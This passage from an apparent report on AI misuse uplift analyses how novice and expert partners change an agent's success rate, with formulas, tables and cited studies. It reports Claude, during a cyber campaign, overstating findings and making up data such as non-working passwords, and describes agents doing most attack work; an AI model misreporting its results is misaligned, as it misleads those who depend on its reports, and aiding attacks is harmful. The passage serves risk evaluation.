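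Much of what the operators did looks like approval, an intervention that takes almost no effort. But they could not safely approve everything, because Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have passwords that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic says the operators had to validate all claimed results carefully, and considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

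These were confident false results of the kind in the table, and they were much less of a problem here than in the laboratory. Trying a password takes seconds and gives a clear result, while recognising that a "secret" document is public takes a search or some knowledge of the target. A novice could have tested the passwords and perhaps identified some of the public documents.

The group was well resourced, and its operators had built the software that coordinated the agents, so the case does not show that a novice could have run the campaign. Anthropic also sees only what happens on its own service, so the minutes in its examples may leave out checks the operators did elsewhere. An agent test with the same model would have understated what this group could do if nobody validated the passwords, and overstated it if the validator was perfect.

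### When a pair does worse than the better of the two

Evidence on such partnerships in ordinary work is mixed. Researchers at the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence combined the results of studies that compared people, AI systems and the two together. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) reports that the combinations often did worse in decision-making tasks than the better of the two alone, while creative tasks looked more promising. Pairs tended to beat both members when the person was the stronger one, but not when the AI was.

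A little algebra shows why. Suppose that a model gives the right answer with probability q. Its partner rejects right answers with probability u and wrong answers with probability v, and after rejecting an answer finds the right one with probability r. The pair's success rate is then

P(pair succeeds) = q(1 − u) + [qu + (1 − q)v] × r

The pair beats the model alone only if the partner repairs more wrong answers than they spoil right ones:

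(1 − q) × v × r > q × u × (1 − r)

The earlier formula for a partner who repairs errors left out the right-hand side because it assumed the partner never spoils a correct step.

If a model is right 60% of the time, a novice who rejects 30% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, and finds the right answer after 10% of these rejections, lowers the success rate to 46%. An expert who rejects 10% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones, and finds the right answer after half of these rejections, raises it to 71%.

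The novice still gains a lot from the model. If the novice would have been right 10% of the time without it, the uplift is 36 percentage points, compared with 21 for an expert who would have been right 50% of the time. A pair can therefore do worse than the model alone but much better than the person alone, as many of Zhang and colleagues' novices did. The comparison with the person alone is what matters for judging misuse, so a finding that pairs do worse than the model alone would be reassuring only if they also did no better than the person alone.

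Human partners may do better if they have a chance to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025; updated May 2026) re-analysed the 74 studies in the MIT review. A typical experiment lasted one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only ten of the studies gave participants such feedback in any condition.

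Berger and colleagues measured how far each pair did better or worse than its stronger member, in standard deviations:

| What the person received | Average difference | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| The AI's explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| The AI's explanations and feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

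Explanations were associated with worse results when people got no feedback on whether the AI had been right, perhaps because a fluent explanation makes a wrong answer more convincing. The evidence that feedback helps is tentative, because none of the studies varied feedback experimentally and the intervals with feedback all include zero.

If people learn with practice which of a model's claims to trust, attackers will benefit more in fields where they get quick feedback. An attacker who tries passwords learns within seconds whether the model was right, and can work out after a day which of its claims to trust. Someone growing cells may wait a week for the result and, if the experiment fails, not know whether the advice or their own technique was at fault. An evaluator who gives people a single session with a model would miss any such learning, so the test should last about as long as an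 attacker could spend practising.

An expert partner can leave much of a model's knowledge unused. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study in which radiologists gained nothing measurable from a highly capable AI tool. They changed their assessments in response to the tool, but gave it too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated its opinion as independent evidence, when it was often based on the same information as their own.

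Macnamara (2026) warns that people may also make the opposite mistake and overconfidently favour information from an AI over information from a person, even when the AI's information is less accurate. Even if the AI gives no opinion and only highlights key passages in an article, the reader may give less attention to the rest. A human partner who is meant to catch what the agent overlooked could then overlook the same things.

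Both kinds of error make it unwise to assume that every partner repairs the same share of mistakes. A novice may repair a high share of faults such as an error message or a stalled run, with little risk of doing damage, but may do more harm than good on technical judgements. An evaluator would have to measure these rates with real people.

### As agents need less help

The faults that a novice can most easily make up for are also disappearing fastest. The newest models in AISI's 2025 logs almost never gave up on the hardest tasks, and the three best models in the accounting test had no tool-use failures. As these faults become rarer, a partner has fewer to fix, so the score an agent gets working alone comes closer to what a novice could achieve with it.

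The balance between repairing and spoiling also shifts as the model improves. The table continues the example above, with the model's accuracy raised from 60% to 90% and the partners' habits unchanged.

| | Model right 60% of the time | Model right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Novice alone | 10% | 10% |
| Novice with model | 46% | 66% |
| Expert alone | 50% | 50% |
| Expert with model | 71% | 89% |
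| Model alone | 60% | 90% |

The expert raised the weaker model's score by 11 percentage points but lowered the stronger model's by one. With the stronger model, the novice would do best to accept all of its output. This takes no skill, so the novice could gain 80 points over working alone just by interfering less.

Real partners would probably adjust, especially with feedback. Checking also becomes less worthwhile as errors become rarer. If each claim takes a minute to check, a partner who checks everything needs on average 20 minutes to find each false claim when one in 20 is false, and 200 minutes when one in 200 is. Many people will stop checking at that point, and the remaining errors will get through. An attacker who can try again may not mind, but in a laboratory a single undetected error can waste weeks.

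Attackers already seem to be leaving more to agents. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI did the work directly or coordinated it, while people set the targets and reviewed what the agents had taken. Anthropic had seen this way of working in one suspected state campaign in 2025. It then spread to criminals, political activists and lone individuals, some of whom ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, so they do not show how often an unskilled attacker succeeds, but they are consistent with the tests in which Claude Code solved hacking challenges for people who put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts.

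Better agents help less with the last weakness in the table. A model that never overwrites a file or makes up a DNA sequence would have prevented many wrong orders by Hong and colleagues' participants, but the participants would still have had to keep the cells alive. Laboratory robots could take over some of that work, though the robot trial still needed a person to set up the equipment.
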